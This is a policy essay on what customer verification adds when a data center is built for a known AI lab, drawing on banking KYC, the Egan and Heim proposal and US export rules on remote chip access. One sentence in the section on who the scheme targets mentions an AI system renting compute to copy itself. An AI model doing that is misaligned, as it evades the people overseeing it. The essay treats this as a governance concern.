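# What customer verification adds when an AI data center is built for a known lab

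## Customer verification and data centers built for one AI lab

Customer verification, usually called know-your-customer or KYC, requires a seller to establish who its customer is. Banks have had to do this for decades as a defence against money laundering. Since 2023, researchers and US officials have proposed a similar requirement for companies that rent out compute (computing power and the chips that supply it), because training the most capable AI models takes enormous amounts of it. A large part of the motive was to identify customers the government could not otherwise see, such as a firm with links to a foreign military that rents chips export controls stop it from buying.

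Developers build many of the largest AI data centers for a single company whose identity is public. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reported that SB Energy, a unit of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will own and operate the site. If a rule required SB Energy to identify its customer, the company would only be confirming what OpenAI has already published. Whether customer verification would still add anything there depends on how much it requires beyond learning the customer's name, and in banking it requires more than that.

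### What banks have to do

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks began as a tool against money laundering and terrorist financing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls extending them to AI compute a natural step after their success in finance, though the history below suggests that this overstates their success. In the United States, KYC requirements come mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act and fall into three layers.

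Identification is recording and checking a customer's legal name, registration, address and officers. Due diligence is examining the customer's owners, funding and purpose. A bank has to assess how risky each customer is, examine riskier customers more closely, and identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. US rules have commonly defined a beneficial owner as someone who holds at least 25 percent of a company or exercises substantial control over it. Continuing monitoring is watching how the customer behaves once the account is open and reporting suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury.

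Banks carry out due diligence because a shell company can have a genuine name, a valid registration and a real address, and a bank that checks all three still does not know whose money it is holding. They also monitor accounts, since a customer whose documents are in order can misuse an account later.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes extending KYC from banking to AI, and it draws on the banking record for warnings as well as for a model. From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people split their transactions across accounts and days, a practice called structuring that later became a crime.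 Compliance is also expensive. One estimate cited in the paper put the cost of fighting financial crime at $40.7 billion for US financial institutions in 2022.

The American version of the banking model is also changing. *Distance from the Truth* (2026), a paper on how payment firms vet merchants, lists three FinCEN actions from this year: relief in February to streamline customer due diligence, a proposal in April to replace the rules on anti-money-laundering programs, and a final rule on beneficial-ownership reporting in August. Anyone who bases AI policy on the banking model now has to specify which year's rules they mean.

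### Egan and Heim's scheme for compute providers

Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, started from a gap in US export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American cloud companies had no obligation to verify who was renting. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on such rentals, which they thought would lose US firms business and push Chinese firms toward suppliers elsewhere. They also saw an advantage in renting, because a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time but can't take back an exported one.

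They proposed requiring compute providers to verify large customers, keep records, and report to the government any customer that fits an official "high-risk" profile. They defined a compute provider as any entity that gives others access to computing power. Most are cloud companies, and they named Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Nvidia and Oracle among those with the most advanced machines. They allowed for extending the requirement to hardware sellers and to large technology companies that use their own compute, though they expected that this would need a new executive order.

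The duty would apply only above a threshold measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a customer's chips perform. (FLOP/s is the number performed per second.) Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so a provider can multiply hours by chip speed to get a usable total without looking at the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train models such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading systems of 2023, which would have covered only a handful of models. Government and industry would revise the threshold regularly, since better algorithms let developers get the same capability from fewer operations. If a customer's needs were unclear at first, the provider would set warnings at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and would end access if the customer reached it without having been checked.

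They expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either very little compute or a great deal. An order worth tens of millions of dollars normally goes through a sales team, which may already run something like KYC to make sure the bill gets paid. So by the proposal's account, the provider usually knows a very large customer's name before any law requires it to. For those customers, the scheme would add the other two layers: checks on beneficial owners, a stated purpose, details of any company to which the customer sublets capacity, and monitoring for usage that does not fit the stated purpose.

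Even there the provider's view is limited. Egan and Heim concede that a customer's statement of purpose is hard to verify, because training a model and running a finished one for users (inference) both take large amounts of compute. They hoped that the type of cluster and how its chips are networked would help tell the two apart. They also confined their proposal to the development of models and left large-scale inference for later work, so it leaves out a good deal at a campus whose tenant may use it for both training and inference.

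The scheme was meant to do more than catch Chinese military buyers. It was also meant to show the government which companies work at the frontier, give early warning of sudden advances, build expertise inside the Commerce Department and provide a checkpoint for future safety rules. If a site's tenant has been announced, the government doesn't need a check to identify the company. The other three aims apply even when the customer is known, so the case for verifying a famous company has to rest mostly on them.

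### The US proposal of January 2024

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) is a proposed rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. It combines two presidential orders and applies to "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out basic processing, storage and networks on which customers run their own software.

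President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 in January 2021, after the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers linked to Russia got into US government networks partly through Microsoft's cloud services. The order told the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, called for providers to report when a foreign person deals with them to train a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks, and to make their foreign resellers verify customers too.

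The proposed rule would require each provider to run a written customer identification program that collects details such as name, address and source of payment. According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), the reports on training runs would include the computing power a run was expected to use, its start and completion dates, and the customer's cybersecurity practices, including past breaches. The department could also order a provider to restrict or close the accounts of malicious foreign users.

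Egan and Heim's scheme sorted customers by how much compute they use, while the Department of Commerce sorted them by nationality. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, a provider has to determine whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, a term that includes any company organized under US law. If they are, the rule stops applying to the account. Dedicated machines that serve a single customer count as infrastructure as a service, so a single-tenant arrangement would not be exempt because of its form. But a provider serving an American lab would only have to check whether any foreign individual controlled the lab or held 25 percent of it. If it found none, it would have no further duties under the rule and would not have to report even the largest training run in the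 world. This exemption fits the rule's purpose, which was narrower than overseeing frontier AI, though it means the best-known attempt to write KYC for compute into US law would have required very little at most of the big American campuses.

The proposed rule never became law. Allison and Triolo expected final rules before the end of 2024. On 20 January 2025 the new Trump administration revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the training reports and the duty to make foreign resellers verify their customers. The older order remains in effect. A March 2026 notice in the Federal Register extended the national emergency on which it rests by a year and still listed it among the measures taken. AGORA lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. As of December 2026 the department appears neither to have finalized it nor to have formally withdrawn it, and US cloud providers have no duty under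 it. A separate export-control rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its application depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Who is who at a single-tenant campus

A single-tenant campus is a data center site built for and used by one customer. It usually involves more than two parties. One owns the land and puts up the buildings, another buys the chips, an operator runs the computers and sells their use, and the tenant, an AI lab, trains and runs its models on them. One company can fill several of these roles, and which roles it fills determines who could verify whom.

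The Stargate site in Santa Teresa, New Mexico, for example, is one of three new sites that OpenAI announced with the software and cloud company Oracle in September 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to build five more Stargate data centers in the US* (2025). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026), part of a directory that the research group compiles from satellite images, company disclosures and regulatory filings, lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user, but names no landowner or developer. In June 2026 the site was still earthworks and half-built structures, with no computing capacity. Epoch AI projects that by the end of 2028 it will have 1,750 megawatts of power for the computers and the equivalent of about 5.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit of AI computing capacity, at a capital cost of $66.3 billion. GPT-4's training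 run, which Egan and Heim had in mind for their threshold, cost an estimated $50 million, so any plausible threshold would cover OpenAI's use of this site.

If Oracle also runs the machines it owns there, it is the compute provider and OpenAI is its customer, so a KYC duty would fall on Oracle. A landowner or developer further up the chain would have a different customer, and verifying that customer might identify only Oracle or a company set up for the project. Only the company that sells the compute is sure to deal directly with the lab.

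It is less clear that anyone will sell compute at the Ohio campus. SB Energy will own and operate it, but that may mean little more than keeping the power, cooling and buildings running. Deutscher does not report who will own the chips. If OpenAI owns them, SB Energy would be supplying the site and its power, and would probably fall outside the 2024 proposal, which covers companies that provide processing, storage and networks. Under Egan and Heim's wider reading, the duty to verify customers might then fall on OpenAI, which would be verifying itself.

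Epoch AI lists Amazon as the owner of the New Carlisle campus that serves Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and Oracle as the owner of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Meta owns its Prometheus data center itself, so there is no outside customer to verify.

Public information about these tenants comes largely from the companies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* warns that images can leave both the chip owner and the user of a site unclear. Tenants' plans can also change, even after construction begins. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* cites OpenAI's withdrawal from a planned expansion at Abilene as evidence of this. The financing in Ohio reportedly allows for the same possibility, since Nvidia has agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI drops the lease and no other tenant is found.

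There are five main positions on what a government should ask of the operator at a site like this:

- Identity checks on a known tenant are empty, because they return a name the tenant has already published.
- Verification is still worth having once it goes past the name, because owners, funders and sub-tenants can sit unnoticed behind a famous company.
- The government should ask how much compute the tenant uses instead of who the tenant is, as in the proposal in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) that cloud providers report each customer's total FLOP twice a year.
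- The operator should have to give notice when the site's occupant, ownership, scale or purpose changes, since those are the moments when public knowledge goes out of date.
- Officials or appointed experts should have a right to examine the site, its records or the work running on it, because every other option relies on what the companies choose to write down.

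## The case that identity checks tell nobody anything new

A check is worth doing if the result might change what an official believes, and if the new belief would lead to a different decision. Checks on unfamiliar renters can easily meet that standard. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that an unknown company renting 10,000 chips through a reseller is a front for someone else. A check that catches every front would find one 10% of the time, which would justify the paperwork. Now suppose the same official thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the tenant in Ohio is not really OpenAI. The same check would then find a false identity only once in a million tries. Both numbers are invented, and only the gap between them matters.

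An impostor would have to get past everyone with money in the project. This weakens the argument that identity checks are worthwhile because even a tiny chance of deception matters if the harm is large enough. Deutscher reported that Nvidia is backing the first 4.25 gigawatts of the Ohio campus with its own credit, and could have to pay up to $105 billion if SB Energy sells the site. A company with that much at stake has more reason than a compliance officer to find out who the tenant is.

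### Who the scheme was meant to find

OpenAI and Anthropic fit none of the cases the scheme was meant to address. Its main targets were frontier labs the government had not noticed and customers barred by export controls. In a footnote, Egan and Heim add the case of an AI system that rents compute for itself, perhaps to copy itself, which a provider could stop by requiring every customer to be a real legal entity.

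The warning signs listed in their paper lead to the same conclusion. They suggest that a government might treat a customer as high-risk if it appears on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List (foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain US technology), if its owners or board have strong ties to a country of concern, if its internet traffic comes from such a country, or if the source of its money is unclear. The last sign is a request for far more compute than developers normally use for leading models. This is the only sign a big US lab would obviously trigger, and it would do so each time it ordered a record-sized cluster, which officials would already have read about in the news.

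The scheme's other aims, such as early warning of sudden advances, do apply to well-known labs, but knowing a lab's name and registration number gives no warning of an advance.

### The checklist against the public record

Egan and Heim drew up a checklist, adapted from banking, of what providers might have to collect. It begins with the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, directors and senior managers, governing documents, and tax number or equivalent. For Anthropic, most of this is on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus for its stock market listing. The cover gives the legal name (Anthropic, PBC), the company's status as a Delaware public benefit corporation, its tax number, and the names of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the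 board. US securities rules require a company to name all its directors and executive officers in the prospectus and to file its charter and bylaws with it. The address given is a private mailbox on Market Street in San Francisco, so a careful compliance officer might also ask where Anthropic has its offices.

OpenAI's details are more scattered. Deutscher gives the Ohio tenant's legal name as OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI names its directors on its website, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, sells copies of company charters to anyone. Its tax number may be harder to find.

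A provider's file on Anthropic would therefore mostly repeat statements the company has already made under threat of heavier penalties. Investors can bring claims against a company, its directors and its underwriters over a misleading prospectus, even though the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not vouch for its accuracy. A wrong answer on a cloud provider's form is unlikely to cost anyone as much.

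Beneficial owners take more work to identify. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which draws on Anthropic's final prospectus, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent, all in non-voting shares. Amazon also holds convertible notes. A cap in their terms currently prevents Amazon from converting them all, but even full conversion would raise its stake only to 23.6 percent, below the usual 25 percent threshold. It is clearer who controls the company. A company set up by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1 percent of the general vote, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of the board. A provider checking who controls Anthropic would therefore identify the founders, and probably the trustees, from published documents alone.

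OpenAI's ownership is only partly public. When it restructured in October 2025, it announced that its nonprofit foundation would hold about 26 percent and Microsoft about 27 percent, with employees and other investors holding the rest. Any later sale of new shares would have reduced both figures.

For each owner and key person, the checklist also requires date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of a government identity document. Most of these details are private for both labs. An official could use them to check names against sanctions lists with less risk of confusing two people, but would learn nothing more about what either lab does with its chips.

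#### Purpose, sub-tenants and usage

Egan and Heim ask only for a high-level overview of purpose, which Anthropic has already made public. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus ties its need for compute to developing, training and deploying its models. The split between training and inference at a given campus is not public. It may not be stable either, since Anthropic has built software that assigns work to chips across several cloud companies. The most accurate description of a site's purpose might therefore be that it supports Claude. Occasionally a deal is more specific. DCD's *Akamai signs $11.6bn compute deal with Anthropic* describes capacity for work on ordinary processors, not AI chips.

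Sub-tenants are harder to trace. Epoch AI's entry for the New Mexico site lists the chips' owner and user but has no line for anyone the user might sublet to. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) quotes the company's statement in its filing that customers want more compute than it has, so Anthropic is probably not subletting much at the moment. That is still an inference, and no similar statement settles the question for OpenAI.

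The only public information about usage is Anthropic's total spending on compute, which Forlini reports was $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic has also promised Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, and it owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. So an outsider can't tell from these figures how heavily a particular site is used.

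#### Which lab uses which campus

The tenants of the largest campuses are easier to establish, because several parties publish them for their own reasons. The labs announce sites to show progress. Route Fifty's *OpenAI's infrastructure platform to open five new data centers* (2025) names four of OpenAI's five new Stargate locations by town or county, including Lordstown in Ohio and Doña Ana County in New Mexico, and places the fifth only in the Midwest. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts. For the New Mexico site, it used a stormwater permit to help estimate when construction would finish.

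Some of Anthropic's deals also appear in documents that landlords and chip owners prepare for their own investors. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, traces one to a SpaceX prospectus, which gives the price ($1.25 billion a month), the end date (May 2029) and the notice either side must give to cancel (ninety days). Another, a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, is in a filing by the data center company TeraWulf. But a deal with the cloud company CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appears in a press release and not in any of CoreWeave's SEC filings. By the end of June 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, and its filing named Fluidstack USA I Inc. as a provider of data center development and operations. These leases are even harder to trace because the published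 totals give little information about which buildings they cover.

The table sets out the results, with a row for the campus added to the items on the checklist.

| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, legal form, incorporation | Public: Deutscher, Delaware records | Public: Anthropic's prospectus |
| Directors and senior managers | Public: its website | Public: prospectus |
| Charter and tax number | Partly public: Delaware records have the charter | Public: prospectus and exhibits |
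| Beneficial owners | Partly public: its October 2025 announcement | Public: Lichtenberg, prospectus |
| Owners' birth dates, home addresses, identity numbers | Mostly not public | Mostly not public |
| Campus | Public for the largest sites: Route Fifty, Epoch AI | Partly public: Epoch AI, capefearadvisors |
| Purpose | Partly public: Deutscher, Epoch AI; no split between training and inference | Partly public: Forlini; no split between training and inference |
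| Sub-tenants | Not public | Not public |
| Usage at each site | Not public | Not public: Forlini has company-wide spending only |

### Banks don't check the owners of listed companies

Banking, the model for the scheme, already has an exemption based on this reasoning. Under FinCEN's 2016 customer due diligence rule, banks do not have to identify the beneficial owners of companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange or the main tiers of Nasdaq. The exemption also covers US subsidiaries at least 51 percent owned by a listed company, and other companies that file regular reports with the SEC. A separate customer identification rule excludes listed companies, but not their subsidiaries, from its definition of a customer.

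The international standard is similar. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, lets banks skip identifying the shareholders of a listed company, or of its majority-owned subsidiary, if the exchange or the law already makes the company disclose who owns it. In both cases the exemption depends on disclosure elsewhere, not on how well known the company is.

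Anthropic (2026) announced that its shares would start trading on the Nasdaq Global Select Market on 19 November 2026, so a bank could now skip checking who owns it. OpenAI is at least as famous, but its shares do not yet trade on an exchange, so a bank would still have to ask who owns it. If the banking rule applied to data centers, the ownership check would be redundant for Anthropic, but some of it would remain for OpenAI.

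The exemption covers only the opening of an account. Banks still have to monitor a listed company's transactions and report suspicious ones, because a share listing shows who owns the company but not what passes through its accounts. The banking precedent therefore supports the skeptics on identification and ownership, but not on continuing monitoring.

### Sellers already ask

Some companies in the chip trade now want to know who their customers' customers are, although they have no general legal duty to check them. Faisal (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, that Nvidia requires neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that buy its chips and rent them out, to list their customers and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips. The article summarizes a report in The Information, apparently its newsletter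 *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement, so the evidence for it is second-hand.

Other reports from the same month fit the pattern. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an Nvidia demand that cloud companies earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that some sellers of Nvidia chips go further and refuse to supply any neocloud that rents capacity to Chinese companies.

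All this is aimed at Chinese customers and scarce supply. If Nvidia asked the operator of a single-tenant campus for its customer list, it would get one name. Still, the reports support the skeptics less than they first seem to, because Nvidia doesn't have to give its lists to the government, as far as anyone has reported, and it could stop asking for them once chips are plentiful.

### What it costs to ask anyway

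The obvious reply is that a uniform duty is easier to apply than one with an exemption. Someone would have to decide who qualifies for the exemption, and "well-known lab" is hard to define in law. A stock exchange listing is easier to define, but the operator would still have to confirm that the company signing the lease belongs to the listed group, which is already most of an identity check. People could also misuse an exemption. Egan and Heim expected some developers to split a large project into smaller ones to stay under a compute threshold, much as some bank customers split their deposits to avoid reporting. Using an exempt company's name could be another way to avoid explaining what the computing is for.

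The cost evidence supports this reply. The large figures come from banking, where Egan and Heim cite an estimate of $274.1 billion a year worldwide for fighting financial crime. That covers monitoring an enormous number of accounts, so it is a poor guide to the cost of checking a few dozen compute customers. Egan and Heim expected the burden to be low, because few customers would cross the threshold and each would already have given its bank the same information. They offer no estimate of their own. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon averages $11 billion a year, so even if Amazon spent $5 million a year on checking Anthropic, which seems extravagant, the cost would be less than 0.05% of the contract.

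Governments would also spend money on the checks. FinCEN, which exists largely to read what banks send in, had a 2024 budget of $229 million and funding for 350 staff, according to Egan and Heim. An office reading files on a handful of AI labs could be far smaller, but its staff would have limited attention, and each file confirming OpenAI's identity would use up a little of it.

A less obvious drawback of customer verification is that it can expose a lab's operations to its competitors. Anthropic rents chips from Amazon and Google, which also own shares in it and sell competing AI models. It warns in its prospectus that these companies may learn things about its operations that help them compete. Under Egan and Heim's checklist, they would ask Anthropic what it is using the compute for, monitor whether its usage fits the answer, and share information with other providers to catch evasion.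 Egan and Heim want this done in a way that protects privacy, but the risk to the lab still grows as the questions become more useful, because competitors already know its name and registration and would most like to see a detailed account of its workloads.

The objection about cost therefore doesn't defeat a uniform duty, at least for checking names and owners. The original complaint still stands, because even a cheap check on a known tenant finds nothing new. A uniform duty is useful because it covers customers nobody has heard of, and a lawmaker would be wrong to count the file on OpenAI as oversight of OpenAI.

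Apart from personal details, the gaps in the audit are OpenAI's smaller shareholders, any sub-tenants at either lab's sites, how each site divides its work between training and inference, and how heavily the chips are used. Shareholders and sub-tenants are matters for due diligence, but checking the customer's identity cannot show how the machines are being used.

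## The case that checking a known tenant still finds things

People who want operators to check even famous tenants argue that the tenant's name doesn't identify the company that actually signed the lease, the investors behind it, or anyone else who can use the machines. Other users matter especially at a data center, because a tenant can give someone else computing capacity without moving any chips.

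### Who signed, and with whose money

A contracting company's name may not reveal who owns it, as a case from Singapore shows. Megaspeed, a data center company based there, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips, as McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. Reuters found about $13.3 billion of deals from 2024 and 2025 in Megaspeed's internal records, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Singapore unit of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, appears often in the records, with billions of dollars in refundable deposits and agreements for computing capacity through 2028.

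An identity check on Apex would have returned a Singapore company, and only asking about its parent would have led to Alibaba. Megaspeed presumably knew whom it was dealing with, and the records don't show that anyone fooled it. But an official who read only a list of its customers' names could easily have missed the link to Alibaba.

The Ohio lease is more straightforward because it names OpenAI Group PBC, but labs also work through other companies. When OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025, it described a new company with four initial funders: OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and MGX, an investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi. OpenAI has since used the name for its whole data center program, so the contract for a "Stargate site" could name any of several companies. If a lab signs through a subsidiary with few assets, the subsidiary's promises about how it will use the chips are worth only what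 it could pay in damages, unless the parent guarantees them.

Foreign investment in both labs is easy to document. MGX invested in OpenAI in 2024, and the sovereign wealth funds of Qatar and Singapore joined Anthropic's funding round in September 2025. SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders and the parent of SB Energy, so in Ohio, SB Energy would be examining its own parent if it had to examine its customer's owners.

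It is harder to tell whether these stakes bring influence. In a memo to staff that leaked in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that Gulf investors could gain some soft power if the company came to hope for their money in later rounds. A shareholder list wouldn't show that kind of influence. It might also omit some of the shareholders' backers, because some people invest through funds set up only to buy a lab's shares. OpenAI has publicly warned against unauthorized funds of this kind. Investors in these funds normally have no vote, so a compliance officer could reasonably care less about them than about MGX.

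US export officials have treated partial ownership as a warning sign before. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Kharon, a company that sells ownership and sanctions data, quotes the bureau as calling significant minority ownership by a listed party a "Red Flag" that requires further due diligence. The bureau suspended the rule that November during a trade truce with China, and the law firm Husch Blackwell (2025) said it would return on 10 November 2026. The investors named above come from the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Singapore and Japan, none of which is under a US arms embargo. On present evidence, checking them would tell officials more about the labs but would not turn up anyone the law bars.

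### Other users of the machines

Even a correct and famous customer name may not show who is using a site. According to press reports in June 2025, CoreWeave agreed to supply capacity to Google, which would pass it on to OpenAI. If CoreWeave had asked only for its customer's name, it would have learned about Google but not OpenAI, because finding OpenAI would have required asking about sub-tenants.

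The cases that worry officials involve Chinese users. Tan (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes two in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reportedly used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data center, and Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 more. Neither case involves a frontier lab's campus, but they show that the country where chips sit and the nationality of the company that runs them can be a poor guide to who is using them.

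A lab that passes on capacity also becomes a provider itself, at least under Egan and Heim's broad definition. SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's AI lab xAI in February 2026, already does something close to this by renting capacity to Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI was looking at ways to sell computing capacity to others more directly. If it did so from a leased campus, OpenAI would need customer checks of its own, and the campus operator could learn about the new users only by asking OpenAI. The current shortage of compute makes this unattractive, but the shortage will probably end during the 20-year Ohio lease.

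Anthropic evidently doesn't regard a customer's name as enough, because it also considers who owns the companies that use its models. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies more than half owned by companies from places where it doesn't offer its services, such as China. It explained that some companies from those places had been gaining access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere.

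Affiliates with log-in rights are the hardest group to trace. Megaspeed's records include about $300 million of cloud-services agreements between its own Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries, so one member of a corporate group can buy computing from another. A frontier lab may similarly give access to foreign offices, contractors or research partners, and its security team would want to keep the list of people who can log in to its clusters private. The Bureau of Industry and Security has set rules on remote access to chips sold to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, opened a route for exporters to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 there. Buyers have to run "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorized remote access, and exporters have to list remote users based in China or seven other places,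 or with parent companies there.

### The rule of November 2026

For years US export law regulated chips but not the rental of computing capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in January 2009 that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

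The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November, narrows that gap without declaring that a rental is an export. A company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that gives certain foreign companies direct or indirect access to a significant volume of compute. The rule applies to access by companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

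Apex would meet the parent test because Alibaba is its ultimate parent. OpenAI and Anthropic would not meet it. An American lab in which a Chinese investor held, say, 20 percent would not meet it either, because the test depends on where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered, not on minority stakes.

The bureau expects due diligence to cover more than the test does. Its summary of the rule says data centers and chip exporters have to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons from the listed places. An operator would have to ask about the 20 percent investor even though that investor alone wouldn't create a need for a license. Small stakes held through several companies can add up to control, and nobody can know whether they do without tracing them.

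"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of a chip's power. Morrison Foerster explains that the bureau counts capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to work as a unified whole, so a provider can't stay under the limit by spreading one customer over several connected buildings. The bureau reviews license applications case by case. The requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

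Some of this may change, since the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up sites as points for companies to contest, and calls the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier data center deals "contestable". But the basic design is clear enough to apply to a known lab, such as OpenAI at the Stargate campus it announced for Abu Dhabi in 2025. OpenAI's own use raises no difficulty under the headquarters test, and this was known before any check. A check is useful for finding out whether OpenAI is passing capacity to someone else. The words "direct or indirect access" mean that the parties bringing chips to the site can't safely check only who the tenant is.

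### Whether a site inside the United States is covered

The license requirement almost certainly doesn't cover data centers in the United States, although the rule's wording is confusing. One passage refers to data centers "wherever located", so Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes a license requirement for any data center, anywhere. But the rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers", and the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the aim as stopping circumvention through data centers in third countries.

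The license requirement applies to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, and US export law defines an in-country transfer as a change of user or use within a foreign country. Nvidia does none of these when it sells chips to Oracle for a data center in New Mexico. Six months before the rule, Tan noted that sales to US companies operating in the United States fall outside the bureau's authority, even when the buyer has a foreign parent. There may be an exception if a lab links an American campus to one abroad. The American capacity might then count toward the total for the linked sites, though only the chips going abroad would need a license.

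Tan describes two gaps that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips, one in third-country data centers and one in U.S. data centers. The November rule deals with the first. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the bureau deal with both by giving it authority over remote access. The IAPS policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the aim but argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and the law firm Freshfields thought it had a meaningful chance in the Senate, possibly as part of the annual defense bill.

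If the bill passed and the bureau used the new power, providers would have to verify that their buyers and end users were not restricted parties, whether the machines were in Jakarta or New Mexico. Until then, the rule does not require Oracle or SB Energy to check who is behind an American tenant at an American site. The strongest legal support for checking known tenants applies only abroad, and most of the campuses discussed here are in the United States.

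### How small a share would count

TPP multiplies the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which comes to about 15,800. Dividing the threshold by that figure gives

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

At the same rate, the 5.1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projects for the New Mexico site would have about 80.6 billion TPP, or about 6,700 times the threshold. If OpenAI sublet 0.015 percent of the site to a Chinese-owned company, that share would reach the level the bureau considers significant abroad. It would account for about $10 million of the site's $66.3 billion cost and a quarter of a megawatt of its 1,750 megawatts. No satellite image would show it, and normal daily changes in the site's power use would hide it.

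A customer with 760 chips could not train a leading model. Running for a year at 40 percent of peak speed, which is plausible for large training runs, the chips would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations. That is a little under half of the roughly 2 × 10^25 that outside researchers estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022. Tan similarly judges that INF Tech's 2,300 newer chips were enough to fine-tune (adapt) an advanced model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. Subletting a small share of a data center's chips is therefore a serious concern for export control, but much less of one for spotting an unknown frontier lab. The chips could still support a good deal of inference, including for military or hacking purposes if the user had a capable open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download).

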